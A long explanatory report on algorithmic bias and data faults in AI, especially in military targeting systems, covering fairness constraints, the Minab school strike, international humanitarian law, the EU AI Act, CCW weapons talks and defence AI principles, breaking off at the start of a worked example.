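# Building Ethical Constraints into AI to Reduce Bias and Data Faults, and Who Answers for Military Systems

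## Bias, faulty data and ethical constraints explained

Algorithmic bias is a computer system's systematic, unfair and usually unintended tendency to favour or disfavour certain people or groups. A data fault is any defect in the data a system learns from or consults, such as a missing group, a wrong label or an outdated record. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) try to contain both with ethical constraints, which are moral or legal requirements put in a form that limits what a system learns, outputs or does. Much of the work on these problems concerns civilian decisions like lending and hiring, but bias and data faults now matter in war too, because armed forces use AI to help choose targets. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, limits whom and what a force may attack and how.

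### How a system learns, and what it looks up

A modern image system learns to recognise a tank from labelled pictures rather than from hand-written rules. Engineers collect the pictures, people label them ("tank", "no tank"), and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) sets out the usual order of work. Developers choose a population to sample from, then decide which features to measure (such as the pixels of a photo) and which labels to attach. They build the model on training data and test it on separate data held back for that purpose. Many models output a probability, so developers must also choose a threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, an object with a score of 0.72 counts as a tank and one with 0.68 doesn't. Once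 the model is in use, the people and objects it is applied to may not resemble those in the dataset.

Training looks for the function f that minimizes the average of J(f(x), y), where x stands for the features of an example, y for its label and J for the penalty on a wrong answer. A low average can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the examples show people from one group and 5% from another, and that the model errs on 2% of the large group and 30% of the small one. Its overall error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. A developer who looks only at that figure would miss the 30% error rate in the small group. Ferrara argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) that a system can be highly accurate on average while discriminating against a subgroup. Careful sampling doesn't necessarily help. Suresh and Guttag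 point out that a group that makes up 5% of the population will also make up 5% of a representative sample, and the model will probably still be less accurate for that group.

Many systems also use stored records while they run. A lender's software may look up an applicant's payment history, and a targeting system may look up a building's function in a database. These records and live feeds such as satellite images are operational data, which can be faulty even when the training data is sound, and vice versa. A model trained without examples of wheelchairs may miss wheelchair users even if its records are current. A well-trained model will still return a wrong answer if it relies on an outdated record, and retraining it will not correct the error.

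The US strike on a school in Minab, southern Iran, is an example of a fault caused by outdated data. The strike, on 28 February 2026, killed an estimated 120 children, or 168 by the count of Iranian state media. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, but satellite images from 2016 show a fence between the two and a separate entrance, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. An analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a software tool with no link to the official target database, and the database entry was not updated, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Officers then reportedly drew up coordinates from the old entry without checking it against current imagery, according to Just Security.

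It is less clear how much AI contributed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and others who blame the people who built and maintained the target lists. Six months later, Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, relayed a Bloomberg account that names the Maven Smart System, the US military's AI targeting software, alongside outdated data and satellite images. It would therefore be wrong to say that AI played no part, but in both accounts the root problem is out-of-date information, which is a fault in operational data.

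### When an inclination is unfair

Any useful detector is biased towards something, in the neutral sense of the word. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is the fullest treatment of the military side and starts from this difficulty. A weapon programmed to attack one type of enemy tank is biased towards that tank, and its users want it to be. A targeting aid that recognises light-skinned civilians more often than dark-skinned ones because its training data were incomplete is also biased, but nobody wanted that bias and no military purpose justifies it.

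Experts disagree about whether "bias" should cover any systematic difference in performance or only unfair treatment. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) traces the disagreement to motive. People who care mainly about reliability use the word neutrally, for example to describe a self-driving car that drives better in London because it learned from London data. People who care about discrimination reserve the word for unfair treatment. States that raise bias in arms-control talks nearly always mean unfair treatment, so the narrower sense is the useful one here. In that sense, bias is a systematic error that repeatedly affects the same people without good reason.

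The boundary of that definition is unclear. A detector that sometimes mistakes a tractor for a tank seems simply unreliable. But if almost all the tractors in the area belong to one farming community, the mistake almost always affects the same people, who would find it hard to distinguish from bias.

Faulty data is also not always biased. The Minab entry was out of date, but nothing in the accounts of the strike suggests that it was biased against any particular group. Accurate data can also produce a result that many people find unfair. Suresh and Guttag mention that in 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have been accurate. Google changed its results to show more women anyway. Cleaning the data can't settle whether that was right, because the question is about values.

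### Three points where bias enters

Blanchard and Bruun sort the sources of bias by where they enter: society, data processing and algorithm development, and use.

Society comes first because the data record a world that was already unequal. Even if an army has a correct list of every militant cell it has targeted in a region, the districts it watched more closely will supply more of those cells, and a model that learns from the list will associate those districts with threat. Credit scoring is a civilian example. Redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to minority neighbourhoods, shaped lending histories, and Ferrara describes how a model that maximises profit on such histories can turn down creditworthy minority applicants. Deleting the column for race mostly doesn't solve the problem, since other columns carry the same information and models are good at finding patterns that their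 developers overlook.

Data processing and algorithm development covers developers' choices about what to label, what to measure and what counts as success. Many of these choices involve a proxy indicator, a measurable stand-in for something that can't be measured directly. SIPRI gives the example of raised arms as a proxy for the intention to surrender, which no camera can observe. A system that relies on this proxy won't identify a fighter as surrendering if he does so in another way, perhaps one customary where he lives.

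Suresh and Guttag give a civilian example of two engineers. One builds a smile detector and notices that it misses more women's smiles than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. Her colleague's model, trained on human assessors' ratings of job candidates, rarely predicts that a woman is suitable. He tries the same fix, but nothing changes. The smile detector's dataset had too few women, so more pictures helped. The hiring model used the assessors' ratings as a proxy for ability, and because those ratings reflected the assessors' prejudice, every new batch repeated the fault.

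Bias can also enter after development, when people use the system. Blanchard and Bruun describe a threat-detection tool trained on data from the countryside that a military force then uses in a city. Suresh and Guttag note that in civilian use, data that represent Boston well may not represent Indianapolis, and data from Boston thirty years ago won't represent Boston today. This growing mismatch between the data used to build a system and the conditions where people use it is called data drift. War speeds it up because civilians flee and change their routes.

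The boundaries between the entry points are partly a matter of convention. SIPRI classifies the absence of groups from data mainly as a social problem. Suresh and Guttag treat it as a sampling fault and reserve the term "historical bias" for cases where even perfect sampling would give an unwanted result. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm from AI, makes the same distinction. Suresh and Guttag's classification is probably more useful to developers. A developer who attributes the absence of wheelchair users from her images to society may conclude that she can do nothing about it, even though she could take pictures that include them.

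### Misidentification and failure to detect

In targeting, SIPRI traces the harm from bias along two paths. Misidentification means that the system wrongly classes a protected person or object as a lawful target. SIPRI's example is men out hunting, or firing into the air at a celebration, when the training data described the enemy as groups of young men with weapons. Failure to detect means that a protected person or object is present and the system does not register it. Software that treats phone activity as a proxy for the presence of civilians will tend to show a village with few phones as empty, and a commander who relies on it will expect an attack there to harm fewer people than it does. (A system can also overlook enemy fighters. SIPRI leaves that aside, as a military problem without a humanitarian risk.)

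How often a system misidentifies people depends on both the quality of the detector and the base rate, which is the share of a group that has the property the system is looking for. Suppose a system correctly flags 90% of the fighters in an area and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians. The table shows the results for two areas of 10,000 people each, using invented numbers.

| | 1% are fighters | 20% are fighters |
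|---|---|---|
| Fighters present | 100 | 2,000 |
| Fighters flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
| Civilians flagged | 495 | 400 |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters | 15% | 82% |

The software is the same in both columns. Where fighters are rare, about five out of six people it flags are civilians, and the screen would not show this to an operator who had learned to trust the software in the other area.

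### Weapons that act and software that advises

The consequences of an error depend on what the software is connected to. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. A loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target, can work this way. If its classifier mistakes a hunter for a fighter, the munition can attack him immediately.

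A decision support system is software that informs human decisions, which in this report are mainly about targets. Maven is the best-known current example. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Such a system would present the same misclassified hunter as a recommended target, and harm would follow only if somebody acted on the recommendation.

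That person is a real safeguard, but the strength of the safeguard depends on time and habit. People tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which is called automation bias. The pace of work makes this worse. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign, or about forty an hour. *ECHO* counts the drift from assisting people to acting in their place as a separate source of bias, and a decision support system whose users approve everything is nearly autonomous. States have one formal chance to look for such problems early, in the weapons review, a legal check of a new weapon, means or method of warfare before it is used.

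### Three places for an ethical constraint

Developers can put a constraint into the data (pre-processing), into the training objective (in-processing), or into rules around the finished system (post-processing). *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these standard terms.

A constraint in the data changes what the model learns from. Developers can add examples of a neglected group or give the existing ones more weight. The earlier model erred on 2% of a large group and 30% of a small one. If each example from the small group counts nineteen times, the two groups count equally, and the model's average error rises from 3.4% to 16%. A rival model that errs on 5% of the large group and 9% of the small one has a higher average error than the first model without weights (5.2%), but a much lower one with them (7%). Weighting doesn't add examples, however. If a dataset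 has only fifty photographs of wheelchair users, the model still has only those fifty to learn from, and if it has none, there is nothing to weight.

A constraint in the training objective leaves the data alone and changes what counts as a good model. Instead of minimising error only, training minimises

error + λ × gap,

where the gap is the difference in error between the groups and λ (lambda) is a number that the developers choose. With λ at zero, the original model wins as before, 3.4 against 5.2. With λ at 0.1 it scores 3.4 + 0.1 × 28 = 6.2, the rival scores 5.2 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.6, and training prefers the rival. Somebody has to decide how much overall accuracy a smaller gap is worth. The mathematics enforces that decision without making it.

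Rules added around a finished system change its outputs or limit how it may use them. A bank can set different score thresholds for different groups so that error rates are equal across them. SIPRI's expert workshop discussed a hypothetical loitering munition with a rule against attacking anyone whose arms are above their head. The rule is humane, but its effectiveness depends on how reliably raised arms indicate surrender.

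Constraints can be added at the same points in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) lists filtering biased text out of the training data, penalising unfair results during training, and steering word choice as the model generates text. Rules applied to the output may rely on stored information, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) warns that checks against an external knowledge base can introduce errors from that base.

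Reweighting or a fairness penalty would not have helped prevent the attack on the school in Minab, because neither changes the records a system consults in use. Even a strict rule against striking schools would have allowed it, since the database listed the building as part of a base. If a rule had held back every target until someone compared its entry with a recent image, a person would at least have had the chance to notice the fence and the separate entrance.

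## What the law of war requires when a system is biased

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. The duty is the same whether the target came from a scout, an old database or a machine-learning model. But Article 57 doesn't mention bias, and according to SIPRI neither does any other treaty provision or customary rule of international humanitarian law. Lawyers have to work out what the law requires when a system is biased from rules that states wrote with human observers and gunners in mind.

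### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The principle of distinction, in Articles 48, 51 and 52 of the Protocol, requires each side to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, and Article 41 protects combatants who are wounded or have surrendered. Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, such as those with a weapon that its users can't direct at a specific military objective.

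Proportionality protects civilians near a lawful target. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what a commander could reasonably foresee at the time, and the final death toll doesn't settle the question.

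Precautions are the practical steps that put the other two principles into effect. Article 57 obliges armed forces to verify targets, take constant care to spare civilians, choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to them, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Yang (2025), in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, separates planning from execution. While planning, people can limit an autonomous weapon's operating time, area and payload, and keep a communication link open so that someone can override it. After launch, the weapon may have to adapt to what it meets within those limits, so armed forces must take most of the precautions beforehand.

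The United States and Turkey are not parties to the Protocol. But SIPRI treats the Protocol's rules on the conduct of hostilities as customary law too, which binds every party to an armed conflict.

### Where each kind of error meets the law

SIPRI's 2025 study is the main attempt to apply these rules to bias. Its researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed five experts and held a two-day workshop in Stockholm, to which they invited 15 people from governments, industry, universities, civil society and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The group worked through hypothetical cases involving attacks on people, attacks on objects, and software that estimates harm to civilians. The researchers did not measure the error rate of any real system. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but may not reveal who said it,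 so readers often can't tell how many experts held a view or whom they worked for. The study is good evidence of how specialists reason about bias, but much weaker evidence of how often bias causes harm.

Misidentification mainly concerns distinction and the duty to verify. In research for SIPRI, Bruun and Bo give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers commonly use them. People with disabilities face a similar risk. A man who shouts or doesn't respond to a warning may have an impairment that the training data never covered, and a threat detector could classify his behaviour as hostile.

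Systems can also misread buildings. In one of the workshop's cases, loitering munitions searched for weapons depots and temporary command centres by shape, layout, architectural style and building material. A depot is military by nature, but a command centre in an ordinary house is military only because of how people are using it, which the system has to infer partly from who comes and goes. Participants thought bias was more dangerous with command centres, because a system trained on too narrow a dataset might mistake a religious gathering for enemy activity.

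Whether a misidentification is a violation depends partly on what the users did to prevent it. If an autonomous weapon attacks a migrant worker because of his phone card, the legal inquiry focuses on the target profile and the precautions the weapon's users took before launch. With a decision support system, it focuses on the people who received the recommendation. SIPRI argues that staff breach the duty of precautions, rather than the principle of distinction, if they act on a flawed recommendation without considering possible bias or further verifying the target.

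Those further steps matter because the reliability of a flag depends on the base rate. In the earlier invented example, the software was right about only 15% of the people it flagged as fighters in the area where fighters were rare. Under Article 50 of the Protocol, an attacker in doubt about a person's status must treat that person as a civilian. A commander who knew the 15% figure could not call the flag a verification. Even where fighters were common, nearly one flagged person in five was a civilian. The Protocol doesn't set a percentage, and SIPRI leaves open what standard of certainty the law requires when AI helps to verify a target.

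Article 52 similarly requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that schools, houses and places of worship are not in military use. This rule protects people only if someone doubts that the target is military. A database entry that lists a school as part of a base, as the one for Minab did, removes that doubt.

A system's failure to detect civilians mainly concerns the rules on proportionality and constant care, because a commander can't weigh harm to people the software has left out. SIPRI cites research showing that the share of people with disabilities can rise from around 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict. Suppose a system detects 95% of civilians without disabilities and 50% of those with them (both rates are invented). The table shows whom it would miss in a town of 1,000 people.

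| | Before the war | During the war |
|---|---|---|
| People with disabilities | 160 | 300 |
| Missed, with disabilities | 80 | 150 |
| Missed, without disabilities | 42 | 35 |
| Total missed | 122 | 185 |

The number of missed civilians rises by half although the software hasn't changed. A commander who relied on prewar tests would underestimate the casualties an attack was likely to cause.

An attack isn't automatically disproportionate because a system underestimated civilian harm, since the rule concerns expected harm. If nobody had reason to question the estimate, a commander who relied on it might have acted lawfully even though more civilians died than he expected. Much therefore depends on whether he, or the people who supplied the system, should have foreseen the error. According to SIPRI, a breach of the duty of precautions doesn't require proof that the harm was intentional, and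 a negligent failure to take reasonable steps may be enough. Errors also become harder to call unforeseeable as the problem becomes better known. An army that never tested whether its detectors miss wheelchair users would struggle to make that claim after years of warnings.

### Can choosing bad data break the law?

SIPRI argues that the duty to take precautions extends to the design of a system, because precautions cover planning as well as the attack itself. States must also use due diligence in ensuring respect for IHL. For a system that learns from data, this arguably includes making sure that the training data and proxy indicators represent the people among whom the system will operate. Negligent data selection, such as relying only on material from Western media outlets, could then breach the state's obligations even if nobody meant any harm. SIPRI is firmer about groups missing from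 a dataset, and treats their exclusion as a failure to take the required precautions.

The weak point in the law is who owes the duty to verify. Article 57 places it on those who plan or decide on an attack, but a company may have chosen the data years earlier, with no particular war in mind. SIPRI acknowledges that private firms build many military systems on foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt), and that developers may not be able to foresee where an army will use them. It also acknowledges disagreement about what due diligence requires. Yang describes a related dispute over whether a weapons review has to cover a system's training data at all.

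The claim is easier to defend when it concerns the state that buys and uses the system. Its officers know where they intend to use the system, and they can ask what went into it before signing a contract. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data. An army that doesn't ask, and then uses a model trained in one country to find fighters in another, has neglected a check it could have made.

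Some experts at the workshop stressed that IHL gives the parties to a conflict broad discretion over target profiles, the sets of features that a weapon or an analyst uses to recognise a target. SIPRI reports this view without naming the experts or giving their reasons. The view has some merit, because the Protocol defines a military objective by its contribution to military action and doesn't list the evidence that an attacker may use. Armies also relied on patterns of behaviour long before AI, and they often have little other evidence when an enemy wears no uniform.

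Other experts told the researchers that very general profiles are hard to reconcile with distinction, which requires a judgement about each person or object in context. SIPRI places criteria outside lawful discretion when they are unreasonable and lead to foreseeable, systematic errors. That seems the better reading, because discretion to choose an indicator does not remove the duty to verify the target. A prepaid phone card might be defensible as one of several indicators that an analyst then checks, but it would not be defensible as the sole trigger for an attack, especially in a district full of migrant workers.

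### The ban on adverse distinction

The prohibition of adverse distinction comes closest to an explicit rule against bias. It bars unfavourable treatment of people on grounds such as race, colour, religion, sex, political opinion or birth, and applies both in wars between states and in civil wars. It covers direct discrimination, such as denying food to some prisoners of war because of their sexual orientation. It also appears to cover indirect discrimination, such as serving every prisoner the same meal regardless of religious dietary rules.

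To decide whether a distinction is arbitrary, and so unlawful, SIPRI takes four tests from interpretations of human rights law:

- The distinction treats people in a way that is unfavourable to them.
- Those people are in a relevantly similar situation to others whom it treats better.
- The less favourable treatment rests on a recognisable status or trait, for example race, age or gender.
- The difference has no objective and reasonable justification.

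A hypothetical case shows what a rule against discrimination could add to proportionality. Programs A and B each overlook 50 of the 1,000 civilians around a target. Program A misses people at random, while the 50 that Program B misses all belong to an ethnic minority that numbers only 100 in the area. If the attacker would cause the same total harm in either case, a proportionality assessment treats the two errors alike, but a rule against discrimination distinguishes them.

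Program B would fairly clearly meet at least two of the tests. Its error puts the minority in greater danger than other civilians at the same distance from the target, who are a fair comparison group. The status test is harder to meet, because the program contains no instruction about ethnicity and may have learned from data in which the minority hardly appeared. That would make it a case of indirect discrimination, as in the example of the identical meals. The shortage of data would hardly justify the error if the army could have collected more.

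It is unclear whether any of this applies to targeting. The ban certainly protects people in the power of a party to the conflict, such as prisoners and detainees, but the part of the Protocol on methods and means of warfare doesn't expressly include it. Some states and scholars believe the ban also covers attacks, relying on a customary rule against adverse distinction in applying IHL. SIPRI leaves the question open and asks states to declare their positions. It adds that states which reject the wider reading arguably still have to prevent discriminatory effects, because they owe constant care to the whole civilian population. The duty of constant care is useful but more general than the four tests, which would give an investigator a set of questions to ask about program B.

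### The EU AI Act and its military exclusion

European Union law does name bias for civilian developers. SIPRI contrasts the military debate with such civilian efforts, citing Articles 10 and 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. Article 10 covers the data behind high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Developers must examine it for biases that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. They must also account for the geographical and behavioural setting in which people will use the system. A developer under that duty couldn't ignore that a detector trained in the countryside will be used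 in a city.

Article 2 of the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The preamble justifies this partly by saying that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. But international law has no counterpart to Article 10. A company that sells high-risk image-recognition software to a police force must account for the groups in its data. The Act doesn't require this for a version built solely for an army, although the consequences of an error may be far worse.

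The start date for the civilian duties has also been uncertain. The 2024 text set it at 2 August 2026 for most of the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest, so developers should check which date applies.

### Bias in the Geneva weapons talks

The main forum where states could write a military counterpart is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. States have discussed autonomous weapons at CCW meetings in Geneva for more than a decade. Decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them.

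In March 2024, a group of states submitted a working paper on bias in autonomous weapons. According to SIPRI, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay jointly expressed concern that "data-based systems reproduce existing inequalities". Ireland separately asked that any future framework include positive obligations on bias.

By December 2025, the working draft of the talks' Group of Governmental Experts, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), included a provision that states should take measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, unintended bias", including bias in datasets. A separate sentence covers automation bias. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, records that the earlier wording was "detect, correct or mitigate" and mentioned AI models as well as data. The newer wording is stronger in one respect, since "and" replaced "or".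 But it no longer mentions detection, which an army needs in order to mitigate bias.

The words that introduce the list of measures may matter more. They describe what states should do "in addition to their legal obligations", which suggests that addressing bias is good practice rather than a legal requirement. Bruun and Bo argue that such measures may be legally required because IHL already obliges states to minimise harm to civilians. In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a binding treaty, recommended deleting the phrase.

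Campaigners also doubt that mitigation is enough. Stop Killer Robots maintains that bias can't be eliminated and wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) gives algorithmic bias as one reason for the same ban. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports the ban without relying on bias, chiefly because of the danger to civilians and to wounded or surrendering fighters. The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects may be military targets only temporarily, such as a civilian bus that carries troops but returns to ordinary use before the strike. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted favoured the same restriction to limit harm from bias, because identifying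 a tank depends much less on judgements about how people behave.

The draft that went into the final session, which opened on 31 August 2026, contained neither the ban nor the restriction. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the draft and keep its references to preventing and mitigating bias, in a statement published as *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). On 2 September, according to a United Nations transcript, Mexico argued for tests in realistic combat conditions because algorithms could be biased. On 3 September, Armenia's delegate welcomed the revised draft's safeguards on reliability and bias, as recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

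The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted two days later that the text was not yet public. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair listed risk mitigation across a weapon's life cycle among the agreed elements. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. The adopted text probably still refers to bias, since the draft did the day before adoption, but none of these accounts gives the final wording.

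Even the December sentence would have put little pressure on a reluctant state. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated before the adoption that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not require anyone to share training datasets. On that reading, a state could declare that it had dealt with bias in its data without letting outsiders check for missing groups. The draft also covered only autonomous weapons, which excluded Maven and other decision support systems, where SIPRI considers the risk of overlooking civilians most acute.

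The states then had to decide whether to turn the experts' text into a treaty. In *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, Varella (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the March draft. At the March session, the United States objected to the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Le Poidevin (2026) reported that month that Russia and the United States were among the states that opposed new binding instruments and considered existing law sufficient. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia repeated that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions.

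Seven states proposed that the CCW's review conference in November 2026 launch negotiations. Five of them, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico and Panama, had also joined the 2024 statement on bias. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference instead agreed to two more years of talks to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it legally binding. Decisions still require consensus, so any member state can block a rule on bias, even a voluntary one.

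## Turning ethical principles into requirements that can be tested

While states argued in Geneva about a rule on bias, several armed forces adopted their own. In one sentence headed "Equitable", the US Department of Defense (2021) undertakes to "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". An engineer can't test a system against that sentence, because almost any effort is a deliberate step and "minimize" sets no limit on how much bias may remain. Someone has to turn it into a requirement, a statement about the system that a test or inspection can show to be true or false.

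### What the principles say about bias

The US Department of Defense adopted five principles in February 2020, after the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, proposed a set in its *DIB AI Principles supporting document*. Only "Equitable" mentions bias. The others require people to remain responsible for AI systems, to understand and be able to audit them ("Traceable"), to test them for well-defined uses ("Reliable") and to be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways ("Governable"). Other data faults come under these four. An outdated record like the one for the school in Minab is mainly a problem of traceability, which covers data sources.

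Britain's Ministry of Defence published five principles in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The bias principle requires those responsible for a system to act in advance against unintended biases and harms, including those that appear when the system changes or is put to a new use. NATO's 2021 strategy has six principles, one of which is to minimise unintended bias in AI applications and datasets.

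The British wording is the most useful to an engineer because it links bias to harm and covers cases such as the use of a rural threat detector in a city. But none of the three texts names a group or sets a limit on acceptable bias.

### Which principles are in force in late 2026

The British principles are current policy, and a ministry guide, Joint Service Publication 936, sets requirements under each one. NATO kept its principles when it revised its strategy in 2024.

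The American position is less clear. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced, "Gone are the days of equitable AI" (quoted in Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). He said responsible AI would now mean objectively truthful AI that the department uses securely and within the law. His strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. It requires officials to create benchmarks for "objectivity" within 90 days and make them a main criterion for buying models. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use". Officials must also bring existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

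The memo does not mention or withdraw the 2020 principles. In *Artificial Intelligence*, from October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still described responsible AI as the department's way of implementing them. The original announcement, the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, is now in a historical collection with a warning that it may be outdated, but a general archive label is weak evidence that the policy has changed. The "equitable" principle therefore still applies on paper.

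The department's 2021 guidance on implementing the principles has little weight in practice. It is a memo, not a formal instruction, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, pointed out in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). One of its six tenets is to build responsible AI into project requirements. When GAO surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects, four said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets. The sample is small for a department with 378 reported AI uses, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the division that helps teams apply the guidance had also filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

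The January memo makes such guidance easier to set aside by creating a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Defense One (2026) counts responsible AI among the "blockers" that the strategy aims to remove. The memo's own list of blockers doesn't name ethics, but it includes testing and certification, which any requirement about bias depends on.

The board couldn't waive a requirement set by Congress. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would require human judgment over autonomous weapons, realistic testing, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes no duty that specifically concerns bias.

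American engineers can still protect neglected groups if they write the requirement in terms of accuracy. A detector that shows an empty street when a wheelchair user is crossing it is inaccurate, regardless of the buyer's views on equity. "Objectivity" is less helpful when there is no agreed right answer. A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asks what objectivity would mean for software that recommends targeting priorities.

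### The step that guidance leaves out

In engineering, "eliciting requirements" means finding out what a system must do. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, argue that defence guidance skips this step and goes straight from broad principles to questions and tools. The US Defense Innovation Unit, for instance, asks project teams whether they have identified end users and stakeholders, but gives no criteria for identifying them. A team could answer yes after listing only the analyst and the commander, without considering the people who live near the target.

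Australia's defence researchers offer a six-item checklist. Developers describe the military context, explain which decisions the AI supports and how it works with its operators, name the frameworks they will use, employ subject experts, and choose suitable verification methods. A separate risk matrix assigns actions and deadlines to named people. Above a certain level of risk, contractors also write a legal and ethical assurance plan, which can inform the weapons review.

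All of this is sensible, but a developer could complete the checklist without stating how many civilians the system may miss. The matrix also covers the risk that an unaddressed ethical issue poses to the project's objectives, which is different from the risk to a civilian.

Principles alone may not change much either. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which software students and professionals who had read a code of ethics answered a survey much as those who hadn't. The study measured survey answers rather than design decisions, but it gives little reason to think that reading the principle "Equitable" will lead an engineer to build a different detector.

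They identify five choices that an organisation makes, knowingly or not, when it writes its guidance:

- How finely to divide the system's life. With too few stages, teams overlook risks, while too many make the guidance unwieldy and soon out of date.
- Whom to involve, and how. A wider circle serves justice better, but is harder to consult properly, and military secrecy limits what outsiders can learn.
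- What accountability is for. Checks before use help to secure compliance, whereas reports afterwards do more for openness and public trust.
- How to audit. Internal auditors know more about the system and external ones are more impartial. Numerical measures can also hide conflicts between principles.
- How much to disclose. If the details must stay secret, the organisation can still publish the criteria it used to decide that.

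The article leaves these choices to each organisation and gives no procedure for making them. Its warning about numbers matters because a team that has to reach a figure may focus on it and stop thinking about the people it represents. Teams still need a figure, though, to show that a detector has failed.

### Procedures for finding requirements

Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, is a method for bringing human values into technical work. It combines three kinds of inquiry. Designers ask whom a technology affects and which values are at stake, study how those people live and what they want, and examine how technical features help or harm them. They consider the system's users and also its indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it but never use it. In a targeting system, almost everyone an error could kill is an indirect stakeholder.

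IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, makes a similar inquiry part of systems engineering. A team describes how and where people will use the system, then works with stakeholders to identify the values it could affect. They ask what benefits and harms the system would bring, how it would affect people's character, and which duties apply. The team then ranks the values, writes ethical value requirements, translates them into technical ones, and keeps a record tracing each feature to the value behind it.

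IEEE 7003, published in 2025, deals specifically with algorithmic bias. Its central document is a bias profile, which developers start early and update throughout the system's life. They use it to record the groups affected, how well the data represent them, the risks, the evaluation results, and any drift after release. Neither standard sets a universal pass mark. Both help a team choose and explain its own limit, but a team could follow either and still choose a bad one.

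The Defense Innovation Board describes a project by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that set out to derive technical requirements for autonomy from law and ethics, particularly the principles of distinction, proportionality, necessity and humanity.

### A worked example: counting people near a target

Suppose an army wants software that uses drone video to count the people near a proposed target, so a commander can estimate how many civilians an attack would harm. The figures in this example are invented.

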